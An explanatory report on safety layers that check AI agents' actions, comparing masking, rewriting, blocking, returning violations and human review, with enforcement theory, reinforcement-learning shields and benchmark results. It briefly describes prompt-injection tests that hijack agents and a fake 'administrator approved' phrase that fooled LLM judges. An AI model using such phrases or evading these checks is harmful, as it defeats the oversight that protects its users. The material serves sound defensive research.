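# Rewriting, blocking or returning the unsafe actions of AI agents

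## What a safety layer can do with an action it rejects

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as steering a vehicle, editing files or paying bills, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A safety layer is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Actions that pass go ahead unchanged, and the layer's builder has to decide in advance what happens to those that fail. The layer can carry out a changed version of the action, block it, or return it to the agent with the reason so that the agent can try something else. It can also pass the decision to a human, or remove forbidden options from the agent's choices so that the agent never proposes them.

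Researchers have studied this choice in two fields that use different terms. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the newer work on language agents, a large language model requests actions by writing them as text.

### The agent loop

Agents of both kinds run the same loop: observe the situation, propose an action, wait while something executes it, observe the result.

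In reinforcement learning, a state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is anything the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives either an action or a probability for each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to get more reward over time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which adds a function that gives the probability of each next state and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards.

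For example, an agent might pay a company's bills from an account with a budget of 100. It has spent 60, and an invoice for 70 is due. The state is those three numbers, an action is an amount to pay, and the reward might be one point for each invoice the agent settles.

A language agent doing the same job gets no tidy row of numbers. It reads a transcript, the running text of messages, earlier actions and their results. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function: here, a payment with a recipient and an amount of 70. An ordinary program around the model, the host, runs the function and adds the result to the transcript, and the model reads on from there. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, a small programming language for writing safety rules, put this loop into symbols. At step i the agent extracts a state sᵢ from its latest observation and picks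 an action aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ), where u is the user's instruction and Δ is the policy. Executing aᵢ produces the next observation, and so the next state. A whole run is then a chain:

s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ s₂ … → sₙ

The chain has room for only one action per step. Once a safety layer can intervene, each step has both a proposed action and an executed action, which may differ. The language agent has difficulty noticing a difference because it can learn what it did and what happened as a result only from the transcript and further tool calls.

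### Where the check sits

The obvious place for a safety layer is after an agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. A language agent's host already handles every call at that point, so a check is easy to add. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can attach a "hook" that runs after the model has written a call's parameters and before the host processes the call.

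A safety layer can instead step in before the agent chooses an action. Krasowski and colleagues classify reinforcement learning methods by when they intervene. Some change an unsafe action after the agent has produced it, while masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the loop more finely and finds seven points at which a check could sit: forming a plan, retrieving documents, selecting a tool, writing its arguments, committing the call, receiving the output and sealing the log entry. Until the call is committed, the action can be stopped with no effect outside the system. After that, someone has to undo it, for instance by asking the supplier for a refund. Tallam counts such a rollback among the possible interventions, but this report does not count it among a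 safety layer's options, because the action has already taken effect.

### The safety function

Somewhere inside the layer there has to be a test. In reinforcement learning it takes the form of a safety function, which Krasowski and colleagues write as φ:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the layer has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

For the bill-paying agent, φ is 1 exactly when 60 + a is no more than 100. Every amount up to 40 passes and the proposed 70 fails. (The figures adapt an example that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give for their checker of tool calls.)

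φ usually has to look ahead, because most real cases need more than simple arithmetic. For example, a car that accelerates towards a wall may touch nothing in the next second but be unable to stop after that. φ therefore computes a set of states that includes every one the action could lead to, and possibly some it could not. It checks that each state obeys the rules and leaves at least one safe action for the next step, up to the end of the run. The method applies only if there is a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety.

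By definition, φ never gives a 1 to an unsafe action, but it may give a 0 to a safe one. Suppose a refund of 30 has reached the company's bank but not yet its ledger. A payment of 50 would be safe, but φ rejects it because the ledger doesn't show the refund. A rejected action is therefore one that the layer could not verify as safe, and it may not be harmful.

Safety layers for language agents also make a two-valued decision, typically with a function that returns "allow" or "deny". An "allow" is much more reliable from some layers than from others. Some layers check precise rules against facts fetched directly from the account system. Others use a second language model to judge the action, as Claude Code's hooks can, and then "allow" means only that the second model did not flag a problem.

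### The responses

The responses can be told apart by what the system executes and what the agent learns about it. The table shows what each response does with the payment of 70.

| Response | Executed action | In the transcript afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | A payment of 40 or less, if the agent makes one | A call for, say, 40 and its result; no call for 70 |
| Silent rewrite | A payment of 40 | The call for 70, then "payment completed" |
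| Disclosed rewrite | A payment of 40 | The call for 70, then a receipt for 40 and a note that the safety layer cut the amount to fit the budget |
| Halt | None | The call for 70 as the last entry |
| Bare denial | None | The call for 70, then a notice that it did not run |
| Return | None | The call for 70, then an error that names the budget rule and gives the remaining 40 |
| Ask a human | None until the person answers | The call for 70, then whatever follows from the answer |

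Masking requires the safety layer to act while the agent is choosing its action. A language model writes a call piece by piece, picking each piece from a list of weighted candidates, and the safety layer can remove candidates from that list. *MENTOR* (2026), which works this way, rules out a tool's name only if every possible call to that tool would be unsafe. In the example, it would therefore keep the payment tool available as long as any money remained and remove only the amounts above 40. The agent may get no sign that anything was removed, and it has an explanation for why it cannot write 70 only if the rule also appears in its instructions.

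A rewrite executes a different action in place of the proposed one, and there are several ways to pick the substitute. In reinforcement learning the layer may draw a safe action at random, which here could mean paying 12, or fall back on a fixed safe routine. It may also use projection, which takes the safe action closest to the proposed one:

ã = the amount a that minimises |70 − a|, subject to 60 + a ≤ 100

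A safety layer can replace a rejected action with the closest one it allows. If an invoice is for 70 and the closest allowed payment is 40, the rewritten action pays 40 and leaves 30 unpaid. In their version of this example, Sankar and colleagues require that the task allow a smaller payment. AgentSpec can also rewrite actions, using a substitute that the rule's writer specifies in advance.

A safety layer can change an action without telling the agent in two ways, which leave different transcripts. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input* describes an option to approve a call with changes. The model sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". The guide's sample code uses this option to redirect shell commands from one folder to a sandboxed one. Tallam's architecture instead returns the changed action to the agent "as if it had been the original", and the agent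 then reasons from it. The bill-paying agent's transcript would contain a call for 70 that never ran under Anthropic's scheme, or a call for 40 that the agent never made under Tallam's. How much is hidden from the agent also depends on the tool's output. A receipt that states the amount reveals the change, whereas "payment completed" does not.

Telling the agent that its action was rewritten takes little extra work. A Claude Code hook can return changed input for a tool call, and hooks have a separate field for adding a note to the model's context, so a developer could use the two together.

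When a safety layer blocks an action, it executes nothing and either ends the run or lets the agent continue. A halt ends the run. AgentSpec formally defines its "stop" response as replacing the planned action with the agent's own finishing action. If the blocked action was an invoice payment, the invoice stays open and the agent gets no further turn to deal with it. After a bare denial, which gives no reason, the agent continues but knows only that the payment did not go through. It cannot tell whether the cause was a spending rule or a mistyped account number, and may try again.

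A return also executes nothing, but it gives the agent the reason. AgentSpec treats the violation as an ordinary observation. The agent reads which rule its plan would have broken, forms a new state from that, and chooses again. Systems differ in how much information they return. Claude Code shows the model the reason for a denial as the tool's error message. MENTOR has a second mode, without masking, that returns the violated passage of the rules and a suggested call. If the bill-paying agent sees the figure of 40, it might offer the supplier a part payment, ask its user for a larger budget, or leave the invoice for next month. The agent makes that choice, and the layer only checks its next proposal.

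Asking a human differs from the other responses because it leaves the decision to a person, who can allow the original action or choose one of those responses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may one day be another Bob, so a rule makes the agent ask for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family member. If the user agrees, the transfer proceeds as proposed. If not, the run stops. Anthropic's guide lets the person approve the action, approve it with changes, reject it with a message, or suggest an alternative. Execution waits for the person's answer, with no time limit by default. For the invoice, asking a human is the only response in the table that could let all 70 go out, provided the person has the authority to exceed the budget.

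Some designs separate asking a person about an action from refusing it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises earlier guards for giving only a yes or a no, so that every case the verdict cannot resolve has to be referred to the user. Its own guard decides whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. OpenAI's developer page *Guardrails and human review* also separates automatic checks from the pause in which a person approves or rejects a sensitive action.

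A system can change its response when an agent retries a rejected action. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a layer that passes a call, blocks it, or sends back corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. The agent may then revise the call and retry, up to a limit set by the operator. After the last retry fails, the layer blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, who receives the full history and all the feedback. For example, the layer could return a call involving an invoice twice, then block it and ask the finance department about it.

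Reinforcement learning has no transcript to show the agent what happened to its action. The nearest equivalent is the record from which training updates the policy, which contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After a rewrite, that record can pair the outcome with either the 70 that the agent proposed or the 40 that the layer paid. The designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer steps in, which gives the agent a crude signal that it did. Doing nothing usually counts as an action in reinforcement learning, so blocking a payment is the same as rewriting it to "pay 0".

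### Four effects to compare

The responses differ in how they affect four things. The first is the agent's beliefs, including whether it goes on to act as if the supplier had received 70, 40 or nothing, and whether that is correct. The second is the account that reaches its principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. The agent may tell them it has settled an invoice when 30 is still owing. The third is the audit record, which should let an outsider reconstruct months later what the agent proposed, what the system executed and which rule caused any difference. The fourth is the future behaviour of agents still in training, which depends on whether the response teaches them to stay within the budget, to rely on the safety layer, or to look for a way around it.

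## Blocking an action, and what a block can guarantee

Blocking is the simplest way for a safety layer to handle a rejected action, and it has the oldest theory. Around 2000, computer-security researchers began to work out which rules a mechanism can enforce on a program if it can only watch the program and stop it. They developed their models for ordinary software, but the models also fit a language agent that requests one tool call at a time well.

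### What stopping a program can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and the access checks inside operating systems work this way. Schneider wrote each rule as a security automaton, a simple machine that reads the program's steps and tracks only the part of the past that matters to the rule. The automaton for the rule "send no messages after reading a file" needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton into the "file read" state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the mechanism terminates the program if it then tries to send one.

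Mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Schneider derived this from the limited information available to the mechanism. It observes only one run, so a single run must be enough to break the rule. (Such a mechanism can't enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the program would have sent had the secret been different.) It can't observe future steps, and the program might end at any moment, so it can't allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

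Many reasonable rules fall outside this class. Schneider's commercial example is a seller who must deliver a service once a customer has paid. After a payment, an automaton can forbid the seller every action except delivery. But the seller can still stop without delivering, and terminating the seller's program has the same result. Halting also can't enforce some safety properties that involve time. No mechanism can enforce "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is 60 program steps, halting works, since a halted program takes no steps.

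Schneider also considered notifying the program of the violation and letting it try another step, which is what a return does. But some rules leave no acceptable next step, so a mechanism that must always notify can enforce less than one that terminates. A mechanism that may do either can enforce everything that a purely terminating one can. A safety layer that returns violations therefore still needs a way to end the run.

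### Holding actions back, and having to answer

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gave the mechanism more powers. An edit automaton can terminate the program, but it can also suppress one action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program never requested. In the theory, such a mechanism must meet two requirements. Soundness means that the executed actions obey the rules, whatever the program proposes. Transparency means that if the proposed actions already obey the rules, the mechanism does not change them. A layer can trivially achieve soundness alone by blocking everything, or transparency alone by allowing everything.

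These powers depend on the unrealistic assumption that an edit automaton can always see the program's next action after suppressing one, as if the program could continue without the suppressed action's result. The model doesn't include the results of actions. As Ligatti points out in a set of slides, even a program that reads an input and prints it back falls outside the model.

Most real programs wait for an answer, and so do language agents. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, therefore proposed mandatory results automata. When the program proposes an action, the automaton must either send an action to the system or return a result to the program. The program proposes nothing more until it has a result. When the system returns a result, the automaton has the same two choices, so it can also change what the program reads. In one example, the automaton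 removes hidden files from a directory listing. In another, it answers a shutdown command by opening a confirmation window, and shuts the machine down only if the user clicks OK.

Suppose the bill-paying agent must follow every payment with a ledger entry. In a good run, it reads an invoice for 30, pays it, and records the payment in the ledger. In a bad run, it reads and pays the invoice but closes the session without recording the payment.

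| Safety layer | Proposed: read, pay, record | Proposed: read, pay, close |
|---|---|---|
| Security automaton that lets payments through | All three run | Read and pay run, then the layer ends the run; the payment has no ledger entry |
| Security automaton that forbids payments | Read runs, then the layer ends the run | Read runs, then the layer ends the run |
| Edit automaton | Read runs; the layer holds the payment until it sees the ledger entry, then runs both | Read and close run; the payment never goes out |
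| Mandatory results automaton | Read runs; the layer must answer "pay" before it sees "record" | Read runs; the layer must answer "pay" before it sees "close" |

A mandatory results automaton must handle the payment before it can tell the two runs apart. It could execute the payment, then insert the ledger entry itself before giving the agent a receipt. That satisfies the rule, but the layer must be able to write the entry and handle the agent's later attempt to write it again. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) had already shown that mechanisms that return results can enforce every safety property and some rules requiring that something good eventually happens.

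The layer could instead hold the payment back, but it would still have to return a result for the agent's transcript. If it returns "payment completed", the agent will probably write the ledger entry, and the layer can then release both actions, as an edit automaton would. But the message is false until the payment goes through, and stays false if the bank refuses it. If the layer returns an error, the message is true, but a sensible agent won't write a ledger entry for a payment that didn't happen.

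An empty answer is still a result that the program may act on. Ligatti gives a trace in which a program asks a server for mail, the monitor answers "null", and the program asks again, endlessly. A language agent may make a worse mistake and conclude that the blocked action succeeded. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so an empty result after a blocked delete command looks the same as a successful deletion.

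### What carries over to tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. The safety layer receives each proposed call, along with the calls already executed, and may allow it, block it or substitute another. Ray proves that such a layer can soundly and transparently enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can recognise a sequence that is still within the rules. Edit automata can enforce more properties because they can hold back a payment until the later calls arrive. A layer that must decide immediately has to either allow the payment, which it can't retract, or block it, which could spoil a run that would have been fine.

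Two further results from Ray strengthen the case for blocking. First, blocking is always available as a safe default for a safety property, because it adds nothing to the sequence of executed actions, so a sequence that obeyed the rules before the block still obeys them afterwards. Second, allowing the layer to substitute actions does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, though a substitution may save some useful work that a block would lose.

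Blocking is also easier to get right. A blocking layer only has to test the proposed action, while a rewriting layer must find a substitute and make sure that it is safe too. Schneider showed that several layers in a row enforce all their rules together if they only stop actions. Ligatti notes that rules can conflict once layers change actions. For example, one rule might require the program to open file f first, and another might require a different file first.

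A block's guarantee depends on the test used to identify unsafe actions. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Enforcing a daily cap per recipient requires only a running total, and enforcing a rule that nothing may go out after the user revokes access requires only a record of whether access has been revoked. But to enforce a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved addresses, a person or model must judge what counts as personal information.

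### Halts and denials in AgentSpec

If the layer halts a language agent, it doesn't need to return a response, because the agent is no longer running to read one. In code, the check typically raises an exception, which ends the loop and passes the error to whatever program or person started the agent. If the layer only denies the action, the agent keeps running, so the layer still has to return a response.

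The AgentSpec rule language can stop a run but has no response that only blocks the action. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One rule for a robot arm triggers on "pour" and stops the run if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet. The other possible responses are to ask the user, substitute a preset action or return the violation.

Wang and colleagues tested these rules on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs Python, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and rules that paused for inspection. By their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Of the other 89, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw at issue. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, consistent with the headline figure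 of over 90%.

Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves and judged 58 of them harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation, which means unpacking stored data in a way that can run hidden code. If the same rules had stopped the agent automatically, about one stop in six would have been unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues tested the robot arm on household instructions in ten hazard categories, such as fire, electric shock and breakage. With AgentSpec, the agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without it. Its success on harmless tasks fell modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight traffic scenarios where a self-driving system had broken the law, AgentSpec made every run comply, though its rules there adjusted the driving instead of blocking actions.

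Enforcement is mechanical, but someone still has to state the rules correctly. People wrote the rules behind all of the results above. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, the self-driving system obeyed the law in only five of the eight scenarios.

### Checks that raised task success

Blocking reduced the number of tasks the robot arm completed, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a setting in which it increased the number an agent completed. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which one model acts as a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. The agent is told to follow a document containing the airline's rules, but the booking tools do not enforce those rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through like any other. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error.

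Small checks run before the agent's tools do. Each check is an ordinary function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It calls no model and changes no data. One check rejects cancellations that are not allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or segments already flown. The others reject wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to a record that the agent has not yet read.

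With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, success over 50 tasks with five trials each rose from 29.6% without the checks to 42.0% with them. A repeat with fresh random seeds and three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five attempts with the checks, compared with 8% without them. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check rejected something, as expected if the checks caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the small rise on the other tasks could be chance.

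In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents without the checks solved this task at most once in 16 attempts, and agents with them solved it every time. The check used only the booking record, so the customer's story did not affect it. Once a forbidden cancellation goes through, the run has failed whatever the agent does next, but blocking it leaves the agent a chance to finish correctly.

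The agent received a structured reason with each rejection, so Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the feedback rather than the block. They also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped, and they evaluated the checks on the same tasks they wrote them for.

The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the correct solution to the task and found that all 161 rejections by the cancellation check were right, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage check were. They credit the cancellation check with almost all of the gain. The evidence for that is a little odd, since removing it from the set of five checks lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6. The counts of right and wrong rejections seem more reliable.

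The approach failed in several other ways:

- On one task the agent kept running into the same check without finding a permitted plan, and failed all five times.
- In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in a check that blocked corrected retries.
- With the stronger gpt-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single unrepeated experiment, but on three tasks the checks fired and the results got worse.

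A designer also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a programming error cannot block legitimate work. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) instead sends the action to review by a human or a secondary set of rules. Only Yang's choice supports the claim that nothing unapproved runs, because under the other design a crash in the cancellation check would let a forbidden cancellation through.

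### When the test is a guess

The airline checks read exact facts from a database. Many rules need a model's judgement instead, and Ray's experiments show how much of the guarantee is then lost. Ray had 23 models score instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite that plants text in an agent's working material to hijack the agent. The layer blocks any instruction that scores above a set threshold. When Ray set the threshold to miss no more than 5% of violations, the layer blocked every instruction, whichever model did the scoring. When up to 10% could be missed, one of the better models still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

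Schneider noted that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any weaker one, and that the strictest rule permits no actions.

Judges can also be manipulated. Ray added one 16-token phrase suggesting that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate for violations by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of 11 models.

Ray also ran a complete agent through 949 episodes, with and without a layer that could block its calls. A layer built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A layer built on a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

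Some attacks succeeded only when a layer was present. In 389 paired runs, the stricter layer prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks that had failed without it succeeded. A block changes what the agent reads next, and so what it does next. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary agents that behave identically until something blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Data from unblocked runs cannot distinguish the two, so a developer has to run the agent with the blocking layer on to find out what the layer will do.

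### When stopping is itself a problem

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly concludes that successfully blocking individual unsafe actions does not guarantee that the whole task ends safely. The most visible problem is lost work, which appears in both the robot arm's harmless tasks and Ray's strict layer, but half-finished work can be worse.

Wang and colleagues describe a robot arm told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The plan has five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. The rule ends the run at the fifth step, which protects the laptop but leaves the arm holding a full mug. In an accounting system, stopping partway might leave a payment with no ledger entry. A layer could avoid this by rejecting the whole plan before the first step, but agents often have no whole plan to inspect because they choose each step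 after reading the result of the last.

Ray's proof that blocking is a safe default assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world. That is usually close enough to true for a refused email, but it fails for anything that keeps moving while the agent does nothing, for the same reason that Schneider's mechanisms could not enforce a limit in seconds. In the driving tests that Wang and colleagues used, stopping was sometimes the violation. In one of the eight scenarios, a car halts in the fast lane because of an obstacle and fails to change lanes, and in another the car gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Their rule for a vehicle less than ten metres ahead therefore resets the distances that the car must keep when following, yielding and overtaking, and the driving system continues within those distances instead of being blocked.

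## Replacing unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement-learning research on safety concerns machines that keep moving, such as drones, which fall if a safety layer stops their motors. The safety layers in this research therefore usually replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works that guarantee safety during and after training, and found that replacing the action was the most common approach.

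During training, an agent learns from the results of its actions. When an action is rewritten, the result comes from an action the agent did not choose, a complication that enforcement theory does not cover.

### Building a shield from a specification

Alshiekh and colleagues brought the shield to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The builder of a shield writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds over time. The language adds operators such as G, "at every step from now on", and X, "at the next step", to the usual "and", "or" and "if". Two rules for the bill-paying agent might be:

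G (spent ≤ 100)

G (accept an invoice → X pay it in full)

An algorithm converts the formulas into an automaton like Schneider's and combines it with a simplified model of the environment that has a finite number of situations. It then works backwards from the violations. Suppose the agent has spent 60 and has just accepted an invoice for 70. It has broken no rule yet, but paying would break the first rule and not paying would break the second. The algorithm marks this situation as unsafe, along with the action that led to it, accepting the invoice. It repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. In every situation that remains, the agent has at least one safe action, whatever the environment does next.

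Schneider's mechanisms did not need this look-ahead because they could always end the program. A shield keeps the agent running, so it must never let the agent reach a point where every action breaks a rule.

One version of the shield masks unsafe actions. Another is placed after the agent, where it checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also propose several actions in order of preference. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, or a random safe action if none on the list is safe. For example, if the agent proposes accepting an invoice for 70, then one for 50, then one for 30, and only the last is safe, the shield accepts the invoice for 30. A ranking keeps some of the agent's preferences even when actions have no measure of distance between them, as with "accept invoice A" and "accept invoice B".

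Alshiekh and colleagues also required minimal interference, where the shield changes an action only if it would lead to a violation. This is stricter than the transparency required of edit automata, which prevents changes only to runs in which every proposed action obeys the rules. Minimal interference prevents changes to any safe action, including one that follows several unsafe proposals.

The method suits only small problems with discrete states. The computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, and the computation needed to check actions grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so their builders mostly use other methods to make safety layers, which control engineers call safety filters.

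### Replacement and projection

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing the substitute. In what they call action replacement, the substitute depends only on the current state s:

executed action = a, if φ(s, a) = 1

executed action = ψ(s), otherwise

Here a is the proposed action, φ is the safety function and ψ is the replacement function. ψ can draw uniformly at random from all the actions φ accepts. It can also use a failsafe controller, a fixed routine that engineers have already verified, such as braking within the lane. The failsafe controller needs only one safe action, so it still works when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions.

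Projection uses the proposed action as well:

executed action = the action â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

The layer must solve this optimisation problem at every step where the proposal is unsafe. One common approach uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe region. For many machines, standard solvers handle the resulting problem quickly. Another approach uses a model to predict the next few steps. The layer accepts an action only if some sequence of later actions brings the system to a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. If the solver finds no such sequence, the layer continues with the sequence it found at an earlier step.

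Krasowski and colleagues had two practical difficulties with projection. Small rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution. The closest safe action also usually lies on the edge of the safe set, and executing it often left fewer safe actions for the next step, with very few remaining after several unsafe proposals in a row.

The substitute also affects what the agent explores. Random replacement raises the probability of every safe action equally, so the agent tries a wide range of them. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent explores the edge much more than the interior.

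### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it holds a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used the same set of safe states for every method and trained each combination ten times with five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions.

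No agent with a safety layer broke a safety rule in either task. On the pendulum, nearly all combinations finished with an average reward between −0.06 and −0.15, where values closer to zero are better, so the methods differed little on this task.

The methods differ more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward of the trained agents and, in brackets, the share of steps at which the layer changed the action. It leaves out DQN, which did fairly well with every method, scoring between −0.05 and −0.15.

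| Algorithm | No safety layer | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward during training than projection or masking, and it intervened much less often. But projection and the failsafe controller both did better than random replacement with continuous PPO, and masking did better with TD3, where it scored −0.16.

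Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervened helped further. With discrete PPO and the failsafe controller, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut interventions from 41% of steps to 1%. Averaged over the four algorithms in the table, the penalty raised the reward modestly for all three methods. With random replacement, for example, the average rose from about −0.22 to −0.19, although the reward for TD3 fell slightly.

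The comparison with unprotected agents overstates the benefit of the safety layers. Three of the four unprotected agents in the table had violation rates of 94% to 96% even after training, so they had failed at the task as well as at safety. The fourth, discrete PPO, scored −0.11, and the best protected version of the same algorithm only equalled it. The task also favours a safety layer because the safe states surround the point where the quadrotor is supposed to hover. Keeping it safe therefore helps it hover there, but safety does not help with every task.

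### What the agent learns from

After a rewrite, the designer has to decide whether the training record should contain the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the safe actions in some state are all the numbers up to 1. The agent proposes 5, the layer executes 1, and the environment returns a reward of 3. Krasowski and colleagues list four options, shown here with a penalty of 0.5 times the distance between the two actions:

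| Option | Name in the paper | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | 5 | 3 |
| Proposed action with penalty | adaption penalty | 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Executed action | safe action | 1 | 3 |
| Both | both | 5, and in a second record 1 | 1, and in the second record 3 |

In every option, the next state is the one that followed from executing 1. The first option is accurate only while the layer is present, because proposing 5 leads to a reward of 3 only when the layer changes it to 1. The third option describes the environment accurately with or without a layer, but it does not record the unsafe proposal.

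The best option depends on how the algorithm uses its records. PPO is on-policy, which means it learns only from actions chosen by the current version of its policy. It makes each recorded action more or less likely depending on how well things turned out. If the policy chose 5 but the record contains the executed action, 1, PPO adjusts the probability of an action that the policy might almost never choose. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy. They store old records, many of them produced by earlier versions of the policy, and estimate how good each action is regardless of what chose it, so they can use the executed action without difficulty.

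The quadrotor results fit this explanation. With random replacement, continuous PPO scored −0.43 when it learned from executed actions, and the layer still intervened at 86% of steps after training. With the penalty option, it scored −0.28 and the layer intervened at 10% of steps. The gap was wider for discrete PPO, which scored −0.42 with executed actions and −0.11 with the penalty option. TD3 scored about the same with executed actions (−0.18) and proposed ones (−0.19), and SAC scored −0.15 with either.

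Training on executed actions did less damage under projection than under replacement, probably because the policy was more likely to choose the closest safe action than a replacement. The damage could still be severe. PPO with projection and executed actions scored −1.14 on the continuous pendulum and −0.52 on the discrete one, two of the few clear failures on that task. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty option where possible, and executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

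### Action aliasing

The penalty also addresses a problem specific to projection. With the same safe set, the layer executes 1 whether the agent proposes 1.2 or 5, and the agent earns 3 either way, so the reward doesn't show that 1.2 was nearly safe and 5 was far off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When an action consists of several numbers, such as the thrusts of two rotors, the proposals that lead to the same executed action lie along a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, or fill a wedge if the executed action is at a corner.

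A penalty of 0.5 times the distance to the safe set gives the two proposals different rewards. The proposal of 1.2 is 0.2 away and now earns 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, while the proposal of 5 is 4 away and earns 3 − 2 = 1. This difference gives the agent a reason to propose actions closer to the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared distance, which penalises distant proposals much more heavily. With the same weight, the penalties would be 0.02 and 8.

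Aliasing interferes with the way many algorithms improve their policies. An actor-critic algorithm trains one neural network, the actor, to propose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the total future reward that each action will bring. Training changes the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. For actions between 1.2 and 5, the true value is constant, so an accurate critic gives no direction in which to change the actor.

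### Filter in the environment or in the policy

A designer can make the projection part of the agent or part of the environment. The same action reaches the machine in both cases, but the algorithm learns differently.

If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes. The critic scores proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from experience. If the filter is part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the actor, and the critic scores only executed actions. Training then has to pass its signal back through the filter using the chain rule:

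change in value per change in proposal = (change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal)

In the example, the executed action is the smaller of a and 1. When the proposal is above 1, changing it slightly does not change the executed action, so the second factor is zero. The critic may have learned that 0.8 would be better than 1, but that information cannot reach the actor.

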